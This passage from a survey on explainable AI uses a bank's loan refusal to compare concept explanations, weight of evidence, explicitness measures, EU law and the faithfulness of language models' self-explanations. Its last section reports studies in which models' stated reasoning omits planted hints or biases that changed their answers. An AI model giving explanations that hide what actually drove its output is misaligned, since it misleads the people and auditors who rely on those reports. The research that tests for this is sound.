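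### Later tests of the concepts and their faithfulness

The stability measure compares changes in the weights with changes in the concepts, but doesn't limit how much the concepts can change. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts and slightly altered an image of a 9. The model still labelled it a 9, but the image's concept values now resembled those of a 2. Across the test set, the concept values of an altered image were typically closer to those of the nearest image of a different digit than an unaltered image's were to those of the nearest image of the same digit.

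Zheng and colleagues also attacked a model that compares each image with 15 learned prototypes and gives each prototype a fixed weight. Because the weights are fixed, the model gets a perfect stability score. But a small alteration to an image of a 2 made a prototype of a 0 the closest match, even though the model still labelled the image a 2. A perfect score on this measure therefore doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. They designed these alterations to disrupt the explanations, so the results don't show that explanations of ordinary images are equally fragile.

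Learned concepts also match human ones only in part. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compares five concepts learned by a self-explaining network, trained on handwritten digits, with four features that people recognise: loops, curvature, vertical lines and horizontal lines. One concept had a correlation of 0.71 with vertical lines, and two others corresponded well to horizontal lines and loops. The remaining two matched none of the four features well. They might have matched something else that people recognise, but anyone naming them from prototypes would have been guessing.

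A developer can avoid some of this guessing by choosing the concepts in advance. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) points out that self-explaining networks learn concepts without labels, whereas concept bottleneck models train on examples that people have labelled with the concepts. The developer of a concept bottleneck model therefore knows what each concept is supposed to mean, but someone has to supply the labels.

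Concepts extracted from a finished model can be misleading too. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding concepts in a network that classifies photographs. For pictures of rabbits, an older method called CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while the paper's own method ranked the fur on the body first. The network need not use the features that people would, so the head may be the wrong answer even if it seems more natural.

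CRAFT finds concepts that approximately rebuild the network's hidden state, but it doesn't check whether the rebuilt state leads to the same output. Bhusal and colleagues took images that the network had classified correctly and ran the network's final layer on the rebuilt states. With CRAFT's concepts, accuracy on pictures of trains fell from 100% to 40%. With FACE, which adds a penalty for any difference between the original and rebuilt probabilities, it stayed at 100%. This is good evidence that FACE's concepts preserve the information behind the output, but weaker evidence for the label "fur", because a person chose that word after looking at the highlighted patches.

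The explanations people see are not always faithful, even when models build them into their computation. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested models that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as linked atoms. Each model marks the part of the graph that supposedly determined its output. The researchers ran the models on the marked part alone and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, with 0 meaning no change. One model scored 0.07 on a set of real chemicals but 0.50 on an artificial dataset, which was higher than the 0.42 for randomly chosen parts of the same size.

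Christiansen and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and dataset in this way. In five of them, the random parts were at least as faithful on average as the model's own explanation. The researchers suggest that some of these explanations may be faithful to the learned prototypes but lose accuracy when the model translates them back into atoms and links. If so, making an explanation easier to read can make it unfaithful. Their study is preliminary and did not confirm this cause.

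### Weight of evidence

Readable concepts do not tell the applicant how common refusals are or which alternative the explanation concerns. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, designed a method that states both. They drew five principles from research on how people explain things:

- Explanations should be contrastive.
- They should be exhaustive and cover every alternative that the model rejected.
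- They should be modular, which means breaking the answer into simple parts.
- They should use quantities that people can easily understand.
- They should be parsimonious and include only the most relevant facts.

*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) contains an earlier version of the list. It includes a requirement to present base rates separately from the evidence in the input, which the later version replaces with a requirement for easily understood quantities. The 2021 method still separates base rates from evidence, using an old statistical idea called weight of evidence.

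For two outputs A and B and some evidence e, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(A | e) / P(B | e)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(e | A) / P(e | B)].

The left side is the posterior log odds, which measure how strongly A is favoured over B given the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior log odds, which come from the base rates alone. The last term is the weight of evidence, which is positive if the evidence is more probable under A than under B and negative if it is less probable.

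Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have flu and the other 90 have a cold. The prior odds of flu against a cold are 1 to 9. Fever occurs in 60% of the flu patients and 10% of those with a cold, so it is six times as likely with flu. Among the patients with a fever, 6 have flu and 9 have a cold. The fever is evidence for flu, but a patient with a fever is still more likely to have a cold. In natural logarithms, the prior odds are −2.20, the evidence from the fever adds 1.79, and the resulting odds are −0.41.

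People often neglect base rates when they judge probabilities, and even experts make this mistake. An explanation that mentioned only the fever would encourage this mistake. One that gave only the final 40% chance of flu would leave out that the fever had raised it from 10%.

The loan refusal is ambiguous in the same way. The model's odds of decline against referral are 2.2 to 1 for this applicant. If referral is four times as probable as decline across all applicants, her form has raised the odds of decline from 1 to 4 up to 2.2 to 1, which makes it strong evidence for declining. But if decline is usually four times as probable as referral, the same form is evidence for referral, because it has lowered those odds from 4 to 1 down to 2.2 to 1. The contributions in the loan table don't show which case applies, because they compare her with a blank form, which no real applicant would submit.

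Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate the separation with a breast tumour classifier. It labelled one sample malignant even though the base rate and the cells' radius and area all counted slightly against malignancy. The cells' concavity and compactness were strong enough evidence to outweigh these.

### Ruling out alternatives in stages

Explaining why a model chose one disease rather than thousands of others would take a very long list of comparisons. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead rule out alternatives in groups:

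1. From the outputs that remain, choose a group that includes the predicted one.
2. Calculate the prior log odds of this group against the other remaining outputs.
3. Calculate how much evidence each feature, or set of related features, provides for the group, and show it alongside the prior.
4. Discard the other outputs and repeat until only the predicted one remains.

An explanation of a flu diagnosis might first give the evidence for viral over bacterial diseases, and then the evidence for flu over other viral diseases. If the outputs have no natural grouping, the method looks for a split with strong evidence and roughly equal halves, so 1,000 outputs take about ten steps. Preferring splits with strong evidence makes each step easier to explain, but it may also make a close decision look clearer than it was.

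For the loan refusal, the method could first compare approve with the other two outputs, decline and refer, taken together. The odds against approve are about 48 to 1, and debt would probably be important evidence because it counts against approve and for both of the others. The method would then compare decline with refer, where the odds are only 2.2 to 1 and missed payments make most of the difference. The applicant would get an answer for each foil without having to say which one she had in mind.

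To keep each step short, the method can show only features whose evidence exceeds a threshold. The statistician I. J. Good suggested 2 as a rule of thumb. If that threshold is in natural logarithms, the evidence from the fever in the flu example falls just below it, so the method would leave the fever out.

The method requires the probability of the features given each output, which most classifiers don't calculate. A developer must therefore train a second model on the classifier's predictions to estimate these probabilities, and its errors can make the explanation unfaithful. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues found that the estimates improved with more data, but in that test both models treated features as independent within each output. Features in a bank's data probably wouldn't be independent, since people with large debts often miss payments too. If the second model does account for such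 links, the order of the features affects the explanation, because whichever feature comes first is credited with the evidence they share.

### Interviews with ten practitioners

The team then watched ten machine-learning practitioners use the method and asked them to think aloud. The model sorted news articles into six categories, such as business and lifestyle, using 59 features. Participants worked through a tutorial designed to take about 40 minutes, then answered questions about the model. Sessions averaged 1.7 hours.

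Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities. They spent a third of their tutorial time on this topic, and most participants ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They still managed to answer later questions that depended on the priors, perhaps because the screen also showed the resulting probabilities. Two people gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with negative feature values.

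The stages were more successful. A single overall explanation could not precisely answer questions about why the model had not chosen a particular set of categories. Seven of the ten participants answered these questions correctly using the staged explanations, and one compared the explanations to a story of how the prediction was made. Participants also liked to switch between sets of related features for an overview and individual features for detail.

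The study suggests that stating a base rate openly may not make it understandable, even to people who build models for a living. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that log odds are a natural unit for human judgement, but the participants rated their familiarity with log-odds ratios at only 3.2 out of 7. Counts of people, as in the flu example, might be easier to follow than a bar chart of logarithms, particularly for a loan applicant who won't have had a tutorial. The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show that weight of evidence works better than other methods.

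### How explicitness could be measured

Some researchers have tried to measure parts of explicitness. *Q-SENN* (2023) describes a successor to the self-explaining network and includes measures of how well learned features correspond to human concepts and whether a feature merely detects one output. The second measure is useful because an explanation such as "this is a 7 because it looks like a 7" is easy to understand but explains almost nothing. These measures cover only part of what makes an explanation explicit, because a feature that matches a human concept could still confuse a particular reader.

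Measures for learned representations are more developed. Ridgeway and Mozer train a simple classifier, logistic regression, to recover each factor from the representation, and use its accuracy as the explicitness score. They do not require the representation to be short, because a slightly longer one can be easier to use. For example, angles of 359° and 1° point in nearly the same direction, but the numbers are far apart. Recording the sine and cosine takes two numbers instead of one, but keeps similar directions close together.

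The accuracy of one simple classifier cannot show whether missing information is absent from the code or just hard to extract. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, separate these by training a series of increasingly powerful models, called probes, to recover each factor. They plot each probe's error against its capacity, which is a measure of how complex a relationship it can learn. If A is the area between this curve and the lowest error that any probe reaches, explicitness is

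E = 1 − A / [½(κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)],

where κ is capacity, ℓ_base is the error of an uninformed guess and ℓ_best is the lowest error possible in principle.

Suppose three probes have capacities of 1, 2 and 3, an uninformed guess has an error of 1, and the best possible error is 0. A code that gives errors of 0.4, 0.1 and 0 has an area of 0.3 and an explicitness of 0.7. A code that gives an error of 0.3 with every probe is missing some information, but it has an explicitness of 1 because even the weakest probe can extract all the information it does contain.

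The team tested several codes on photographs of a robot arm, which varied in factors such as the colour and size of the object the arm held. In the table, informativeness is how well a neural-network probe of any size can recover these factors from a code. The last two columns give explicitness for two kinds of probe.

| Code | Informativeness | Explicitness, neural network | Explicitness, decision trees |
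|---|---|---|---|
| True factors with noise added | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| True factors mixed together linearly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The mixed factors are perfectly explicit for the neural network because its simplest version is a linear formula, which can undo the mixing. Decision trees examine one number at a time, so they need much more capacity to undo it. A person would probably find the mixed factors useless because every number would combine colour, size and position.

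Across 30 codes, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with linear models' performance on 14 further tasks. Eastwood and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure is useful in practice. However, they built the tasks from the same factors that the codes had to reveal, which makes the correlation less surprising.

Researchers could adapt this measure to explanations by replacing the probes with people. They could give people different amounts of reading time or training and plot how accurately they predict the model's outputs from its explanations. A letter that applicants could use after one reading would score close to 1, while a chart of log odds that helped only after a tutorial would score lower, even if both eventually led to the same accuracy. The scores would depend on who took part, just as the table's scores depend on the probe, so a bank would have to test its letters on applicants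 rather than its own engineers. The nearest results so far are the response times Lage and colleagues recorded for different sets of rules.

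## How the criteria conflict

An ideal refusal letter would be short, make the comparison the applicant has in mind, name the causes that matter to her and leave her nothing to work out. The bank often can't write such a letter, because improving it on one criterion can make it worse on another. Whether two criteria conflict depends on how many outputs the model has, how close the causes are in size and who reads the letter.

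### The criteria in pairs

Contrast shortens an explanation when there is a single foil close to the actual output. If the foil is referral, the bank only needs to mention missed payments. A distant foil can lengthen the explanation. Missed payments alone guarantee refusal, so the bank could mention only those if it named no foil, but to explain why it refused the applicant rather than approving them, it must also mention debt and short credit history.

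An explainer who doesn't know the foil may try to cover every possible foil. With K possible outputs, that takes K − 1 contrasts. The two contrasts for the loan refusal contain eight non-zero contributions, compared with five in the plain decline column. A model with 1,000 outputs would need 999 contrasts, so some methods rule out alternatives in groups.

Contrast also makes an explanation more selective, because it drops causes that count equally for the fact and the foil. This suits an applicant but can leave an auditor without the information she needs. Debt barely features in the contrast with referral, and address, which never affects this model's output, appears in no contrast. An auditor couldn't learn from any number of contrasts whether the model reads applicants' addresses.

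An explanation that selects facts for one reader can mislead another. Suppose the bank assumes that the applicant already knows about her debt and missed payments, so its letter mentions only her short credit history, which is new to her. An auditor who read the letter would probably conclude that the short history caused the refusal, although it slightly favoured referral over decline and removing it would not have changed the output.

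Simplicity and explicitness conflict most visibly in the length of the letter. "We declined your application because of missed payments" has eight words. A more explicit version is: "We declined your application instead of referring it to a member of staff because of missed payments. The model declines every application with missed payments. It declines one application in five overall." This version has 32 words because it also states the foil, the scope and a base rate (invented for this example). Both versions name one cause, so they are equally simple if one counts causes, but the second is four times as long.

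Naming only the largest cause can make explanations unstable, just as reporting only the nearest change can. Suppose two applicants differ only by a tiny amount of debt. Debt adds 1.51 points toward decline rather than approval for one and 1.49 for the other, while missed payments add 1.50 for both. The full lists of contributions differ by 0.02 points, but a bank that names only the largest cause would name debt in one letter and missed payments in the other. If unmentioned causes count as zero, the letters differ by 3.01 points, about 150 times as much as the full lists. The bank could name every cause within a set distance of the largest, but then other applicants would fall just on either side of that cutoff.

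Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, note that stability can conflict with faithfulness when the model's decisions are unstable. If a model treats two nearly identical applicants differently, faithful explanations of the two decisions have to differ as well. They also list a conflict between faithfulness and coherence (agreement with what the reader already knows).

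The table summarises the pairs.

| Pair | They help each other when | They clash when | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, simplicity | there is one nearby foil | there are many foils, or the foil is distant | one change leads to referral, three to approval |
| Contrast, selectivity | the reader cares only about differences | the reader needs a shared cause | debt almost disappears against referral |
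| Contrast, explicitness | the explainer states the foil | the reader assumes a different foil | "missed payments" sounds like the only obstacle to approval |
| Simplicity, selectivity | a few causes clearly dominate | causes are nearly tied | 0.02 points of debt change the stated reason |
| Simplicity, explicitness | plain words replace unfamiliar numbers | the reader needs the foil, base rate and scope | eight words become 32 |
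| Selectivity, explicitness | the reader can understand the chosen causes | another reader lacks the first one's knowledge | an auditor blames the short credit history |
| Selectivity, faithfulness | the explainer picks influential causes | the explainer picks the causes people expect | low income sounds right but contributed little |

### Six explanations compared

These conflicts matter less if people consistently prefer one kind of explanation. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) reports a survey experiment that compared six kinds. Ahn and Alikhani recruited 839 US adults in early 2022 and analysed answers from 698 of them. Each participant read one of six scenarios: a loan refusal, a driving app that predicted a late arrival, good or bad news from a medical diagnosis, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. Participants then ranked all six explanations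 of the outcome.

| Explanation | Comparison | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | all causes |
| Counterfactual | the person in a hypothetical situation | minimal |
| Contrast with others | someone who got the opposite outcome | minimal |
| Contrast with the past | the person at an earlier time, with the opposite outcome | minimal |
| Case-based, thorough | others who got the same outcome | all causes |
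| Case-based, minimal | others who got the same outcome | minimal |

Participants ranked the explanations on whether they gave enough detail, and on understanding, usefulness, trust and overall preference. With the six scenarios combined, the complete explanation came first on all five measures and the minimal case-based one came last. The counterfactual explanation came second to last for detail and understanding.

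Participants also ranked the explanations by how easily they could tell important information from unimportant information, and the complete explanation did significantly worse than four of the others. It did better than all of them when participants ranked how much each explanation helped them grasp why they had received the outcome.

For the loan refusal, participants liked the complete explanation less than in the other scenarios, and they liked the counterfactual and the contrast with others most. The contrast with the past did about as well as the complete explanation for the late arrival, and so did the contrast with others for the bad medical news. Ahn and Alikhani suggest that contrast suits the loan because the applicant either wins or loses, but the scenarios also differed in their wording, their features and the changes a person could make.

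Some of the variation came from differences between participants. In written comments, 13 disliked all comparisons and 14 disliked comparisons with others, while 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people. Participants with more education found the complete explanation more understandable. Many of the statistical links were weak, however. For example, the standardised coefficient between the unwelcome film recommendation and a preference for the contrast with the past was 0.12, where 0 means no link and values near 1 mean a strong one.

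All three explanations that drew a contrast with a different outcome gave minimal information, and the only one without any comparison gave all the causes. The complete explanation may have done best because it gave more information, so the results do not show that contrast is worse than no contrast. The two case-based explanations are the closest to a fair test of whether more information helps, since both refer to people with the same outcome, and the thorough one did better. But seeing all six explanations side by side may have made the short ones look incomplete to participants, and a real applicant would see only one.

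Ahn and Alikhani also propose that fuller explanations have less "bias", a term they borrow from statistics. They mean that a minimal explanation may leave out features a person expected, while a complete one is more likely to include them but risks overwhelming the reader. This is an assumption behind the study's design. They measured neither this kind of bias nor prejudice in participants' judgements.

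The comments do suggest that people prefer explanations that fit their beliefs. In 135 responses, participants justified their rankings by citing particular features. For the loan, they mentioned employment and income 17 times each, often because they were sure that these must matter. The bank in the running example could exploit this by falsely blaming low income. Ahn and Alikhani told participants to assume that the system was accurate and did not test what they had understood, so a high ranking shows only that participants found an explanation plausible.

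### How the purpose changes the priorities

An engineer, an auditor and a person making an everyday decision can reasonably want different things from an explanation of the same output. In 2022, Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 XAI experts and 32 crowdworkers with investment experience. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how important each of 12 criteria was for particular uses of explanations. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan assessment or medical diagnosis, while the crowdworkers all considered an investment assistant.

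The table gives the experts' average ratings for three uses. Decision support means helping somebody decide whether to follow an AI recommendation.

| Criterion | Debugging | Decision support | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Openness about the explanation's limits | 4.06 | 4.11 | 4.43 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.49 |
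| Compactness | 3.42 | 3.31 | 3.03 |
| Answering follow-up questions | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Fit to the person's needs and preferences | 2.67 | 3.43 | 2.57 |

Completeness shifts the most. It ranked last of the 12 criteria for decision support and third for auditing. One expert explained that completeness matters more when someone needs to understand the whole system, whereas a person with a single recommendation mostly needs to know how certain it is. Stability ranked second for debugging. An engineer who changes the model in response to an explanation wants to know that the same fault affects similar cases.

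The experts' priorities varied significantly with the explanation's use but not with the application. Knowing whether the reader is an auditor could therefore help more in deciding what to include in an explanation than knowing whether the model assesses loans or illnesses. But the survey averaged only seven experts per application, so it could easily have missed real differences between applications.

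Crowdworkers gave compactness low ratings throughout, and it came last overall, at 2.98 compared with 4.05 for ease of understanding. This fits the popularity of complete explanations in Ahn and Alikhani's study and suggests that people value shortness mainly when it makes an explanation easier to follow. But people may misjudge what helps them. In the apartment-price experiments, those who saw the most information were the worst at predicting the model's output.

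The survey measured opinions about imagined tasks, so it can't show which explanations would have helped participants do those tasks. It also had no criterion for contrast. The closest criterion was the ability to answer follow-up questions, since a user could ask why the AI didn't produce a particular alternative.

### What European law asks for

European law requires information to be both full and concise, so completeness and simplicity conflict. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to reconcile them in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her as a poor credit risk.

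According to the judgment, reproduced in the legal database BAILII, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. An Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. According to the court that later referred the case, the score she received indicated very good credit standing, while the actual assessment treated her as not creditworthy. The company's explanation was short, but it was hardly explicit and apparently not faithful.

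An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose much more: the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check that it had applied the same rule.

The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, entitles a person to "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles the system used. This information must be given in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used, and the Court saw value in telling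 her how far a change in those data would have led to a different result. The purpose is to let her understand and challenge the decision.

For the loan refusal, the ruling seems to favour combining a list with a counterfactual explanation. The letter would list all five features, including address, because the model used them all. It would then state that without the missed payments, the model would have referred the application to a human. This is easy with five features, but with hundreds the bank would again have to decide which were relevant, and the Court's wording sets no number.

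Article 86 of the AI Act also covers systems like the bank's. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) quotes the article as requiring "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A "clear" explanation has to be explicit, but the bank can be selective because it only has to explain the "main elements". The article doesn't mention a foil. It applies only where other European law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR ruling may matter more to a refused applicant.

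The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that an amending law postponed the rules for classifying and regulating systems like the bank's until 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so it is unclear how much an applicant could get from it before then.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues compared five technical criteria with five legal ones. Two of the legal criteria are truthfulness, which requires accurate and complete information, and intelligibility, which requires plain language and a clear presentation. The researchers acknowledge that detailed explanations are often harder to understand, so an explanation has to balance truthfulness and intelligibility. Neither list includes contrast, although the Court's remark about changes in the data comes close.

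One of their technical criteria, homogeneity, requires explanations to be equally faithful for different groups of people, which no one can check from a single letter. If the bank's short letters described the model accurately for older applicants but not for younger ones, the explanations could be unfair even if the refusals were fair.

Explaining a decision means describing how the system reached it, while justifying it means showing that it was lawful and fair. A bank's letter refusing credit could fully explain the refusal by naming the applicant's debt and missed payments without showing that the bank had obtained the payment records lawfully. Adding that information would help the applicant challenge the decision, but it would make the letter longer and draw attention away from the causes.

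Legislators can decide how detailed an explanation must be, as they have in consumer law. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe rules that require online marketplaces to disclose the main parameters they use to rank products, and the parameters' relative importance. The marketplaces don't have to explain each ranking or reveal the detailed workings of their algorithms. An equivalent rule for loans would permit a short list such as "missed payments, then debt", but the applicant would have to work out how it applied to her.

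Krutský and colleagues propose choosing criteria according to a person's role under the AI Act. They treat faithfulness as essential for everyone, then give each role its own priorities:

- The subject of a decision, such as the loan applicant, needs an explanation that is easy to understand and suggests how to change the outcome.
- The deployer, here the bank, needs one that stays stable and that staff can check against their own expertise.
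- The auditor also needs to check it against expert knowledge. Němeček, Krutský and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI*, an earlier version of the proposal, add that the method must work on models of any size.
- The provider, which develops the model, needs an explanation that suggests how to improve it.

Contrast matters most for the applicant, since Krutský and colleagues count it as part of actionability. They argue for their scheme but did not test it on people in these roles. They also assume that an applicant mainly wants a different outcome. An applicant who suspects discrimination has more in common with the auditor, and advice on reapplying would not answer her question.

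### Proposed ways out

Providing detail in layers can reduce the conflict between simplicity and completeness. The applicant first sees one or two causes, and can then open the full list, the base rate and the scope. Ahn and Alikhani recommend letting people choose between simple and detailed explanations and click on a feature to find out what it means. Their results give this some indirect support, because participants found the complete explanation the most informative but hard to sort through. The ten practitioners who tried weight of evidence also liked moving between an overview and individual features.

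The film-review experiments tested something similar by greying out words instead of hiding them, with mixed results. Those readers could see both layers at once, but an applicant who has to click to see the second layer may never do so. A second layer therefore works better as a supplement to a well-chosen first layer than as a substitute for one.

Another proposal is a dialogue in which the user names the foil. The explainer then gives one contrast instead of K − 1 and doesn't have to guess the foil. But in the exercise experiment, using participants' own answers as foils did not teach them significantly more than one-sided explanations did. People may also want dialogue less than researchers expect. For decision support, the experts whom Liao and colleagues surveyed gave answering follow-up questions an average rating of 4.29, their highest for any criterion, while the crowdworkers gave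 it 3.81 and ranked six other criteria above it.

The loan applicant also can't name a foil she has never heard of. If she doesn't know that the bank refers some applications to a human, she will ask about approval and never learn that her missed payments alone prevented a referral. The bank could solve this by listing the possible outputs before asking which one she expected.

The bank could also write separate explanations for different readers. The evidence that readers' needs differ is stronger than the evidence that separate explanations would meet those needs. Liao and colleagues found that priorities differed clearly between uses, and Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues argue that an applicant who wants to reapply and a data scientist debugging the model need fundamentally different explanations. Tailoring explanations to individual personalities has less support. The crowdworkers liked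 the idea, giving it an average rating of 3.88 compared with the experts' 3.14, but Ahn and Alikhani found mostly weak or indirect links between personal traits and preferences.

Separate explanations make it easier for the bank to give its readers inconsistent accounts. To prevent this, the bank could derive every version from one record and give the auditor both the record and the letter. For the loan model, the record would be the full table of 15 contributions. The auditor could then check that each cause in the letter appears in the table with the right direction and size, and look for important causes that the letter leaves out. With a deep network, the record would be an estimate, so the auditor would have to test whether it is faithful to the network before using it to judge the letter.

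## Explanations that language models write about their own outputs

Suppose the bank replaces the loan classifier with a large language model. The model reads the application and writes "decline", but it provides no table of contributions for an auditor to check. When a clerk asks for the reason, the model writes, "I declined this application instead of referring it to a member of staff because of the missed payments." The sentence is short, names the foil, picks one cause and uses plain words, so it seems to meet all four criteria. But the model could have written the same sentence even if the applicant's address had decided the outcome, because missed payments are a familiar reason for refusing credit and language models are good at producing familiar reasons.

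Researchers call an explanation that a language model writes about its own output a self-explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for user-friendly systems is making self-explanations more plausible and perhaps, as a result, less faithful. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task. They concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

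### Explanations after the answer and reasoning before it

A model can write its explanation after the answer or before it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, expresses the two orders as formulas. If x is the input, ŷ the answer and z an explanation that comes afterwards, the model generates

ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ).

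The sign ~ means that the model draws its text from a probability distribution, and the bar means "given". In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model first writes intermediate steps r:

r ~ p(r | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r).

An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, so it is at best an accurate report. Reasoning written first can influence the answer, because the model processes those steps before answering, but it may still be a rationalisation. The bank's language model might work through debt, missed payments and income and then write "decline", even though it would have done so whatever those steps contained. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts how Lanham and colleagues tested for this in Claude models in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it to find out whether the answer depended on it.

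*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on naturally worded prompts without tricks. Some models had a systematic bias that never appeared in their reasoning, while others used plainly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of steps before answering, were generally more faithful but not free of these faults.

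### Planting a cue

One common test of faithfulness adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. A model answers a multiple-choice question. Researchers then ask it again after adding a sentence in front of the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is not the model's original answer. If the model switches to B, the sentence probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

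The bank's auditor could run the same test by adding a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model then switches from "refer" to "decline" but its explanation mentions only the missed payments, the explanation has left out the note that caused the switch.

Tests of this kind led Chen and colleagues to the conclusion in their title, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The rate of omission can vary widely with the cue. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Another experiment found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but it used only hints that invited the model to agree with somebody's opinion. A model's score on one kind of hint is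 therefore weak evidence of how it treats another kind.

Critics dispute what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the cue. In one version of this objection, summarised by Sun, the text may be incomplete because the model had limited space to write it. That would make the omission less misleading, but the loan applicant's letter would still lack the deciding cause. A model can also make the opposite error and mention a cue that had no influence on its reasoning.

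### Predicting the answers to related inputs

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations by their use to an observer. If an explanation accurately describes how a model decides, it should help somebody predict what the same model will do with a similar case. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
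2. The researchers choose another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first model's answer and predicts what it will answer in the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the score is

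(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have delivered 9 of the 30 points available, and the score is 30%.

The team used five predictors to test 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. On average, explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to scores of 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the models' step-by-step reasoning instead.

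Any sensible text might help a predictor, even if it didn't describe the right model, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
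| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. The advantage is statistically clear but small. An explanation that a different model wrote about its own answer gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit, perhaps because these models decide such cases in similar ways.

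In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Scores were lowest on these moral dilemmas, at 6.0% on average, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8%.

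Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, while always predicting its most likely answer would have scored 77.8%.

### Whether the two tests measure the same thing

An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the manager's note makes the bank's model decline an application, but the model's explanation mentions only missed payments. The explanation fails the cue test, but if missed payments do affect how the model treats similar applications, it will help a predictor and do well on the other test. If the model instead writes only "I declined because the manager expected it", the explanation passes the cue test but doesn't help a predictor work out what the model would decide if the next application had the same note and a smaller debt.

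The prediction test also misses any influence that stays constant. If the note appears in every prompt, comparing applications will never reveal its effect. A cue test can reveal it, but only if the auditor thinks to test that note.

Mayne and colleagues object that cue tests will stop working as models improve, because the tests only work when the cue sways the model. They point out that Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. The objection is reasonable for crude hints about a professor's opinion, but weaker against the finding that models also fail to mention biases on ordinary prompts, though Mayne and colleagues expect those errors to become rarer too.

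Their own test has a different weakness, which they acknowledge. It measures an average, and a good average doesn't rule out a hidden influence in a particular case. All the main tasks had two possible answers, and the models had no clear incentive to misreport. The positive result is compatible with the omissions, because a self-explanation can contain useful information about a model and still leave out what mattered most in a particular case.

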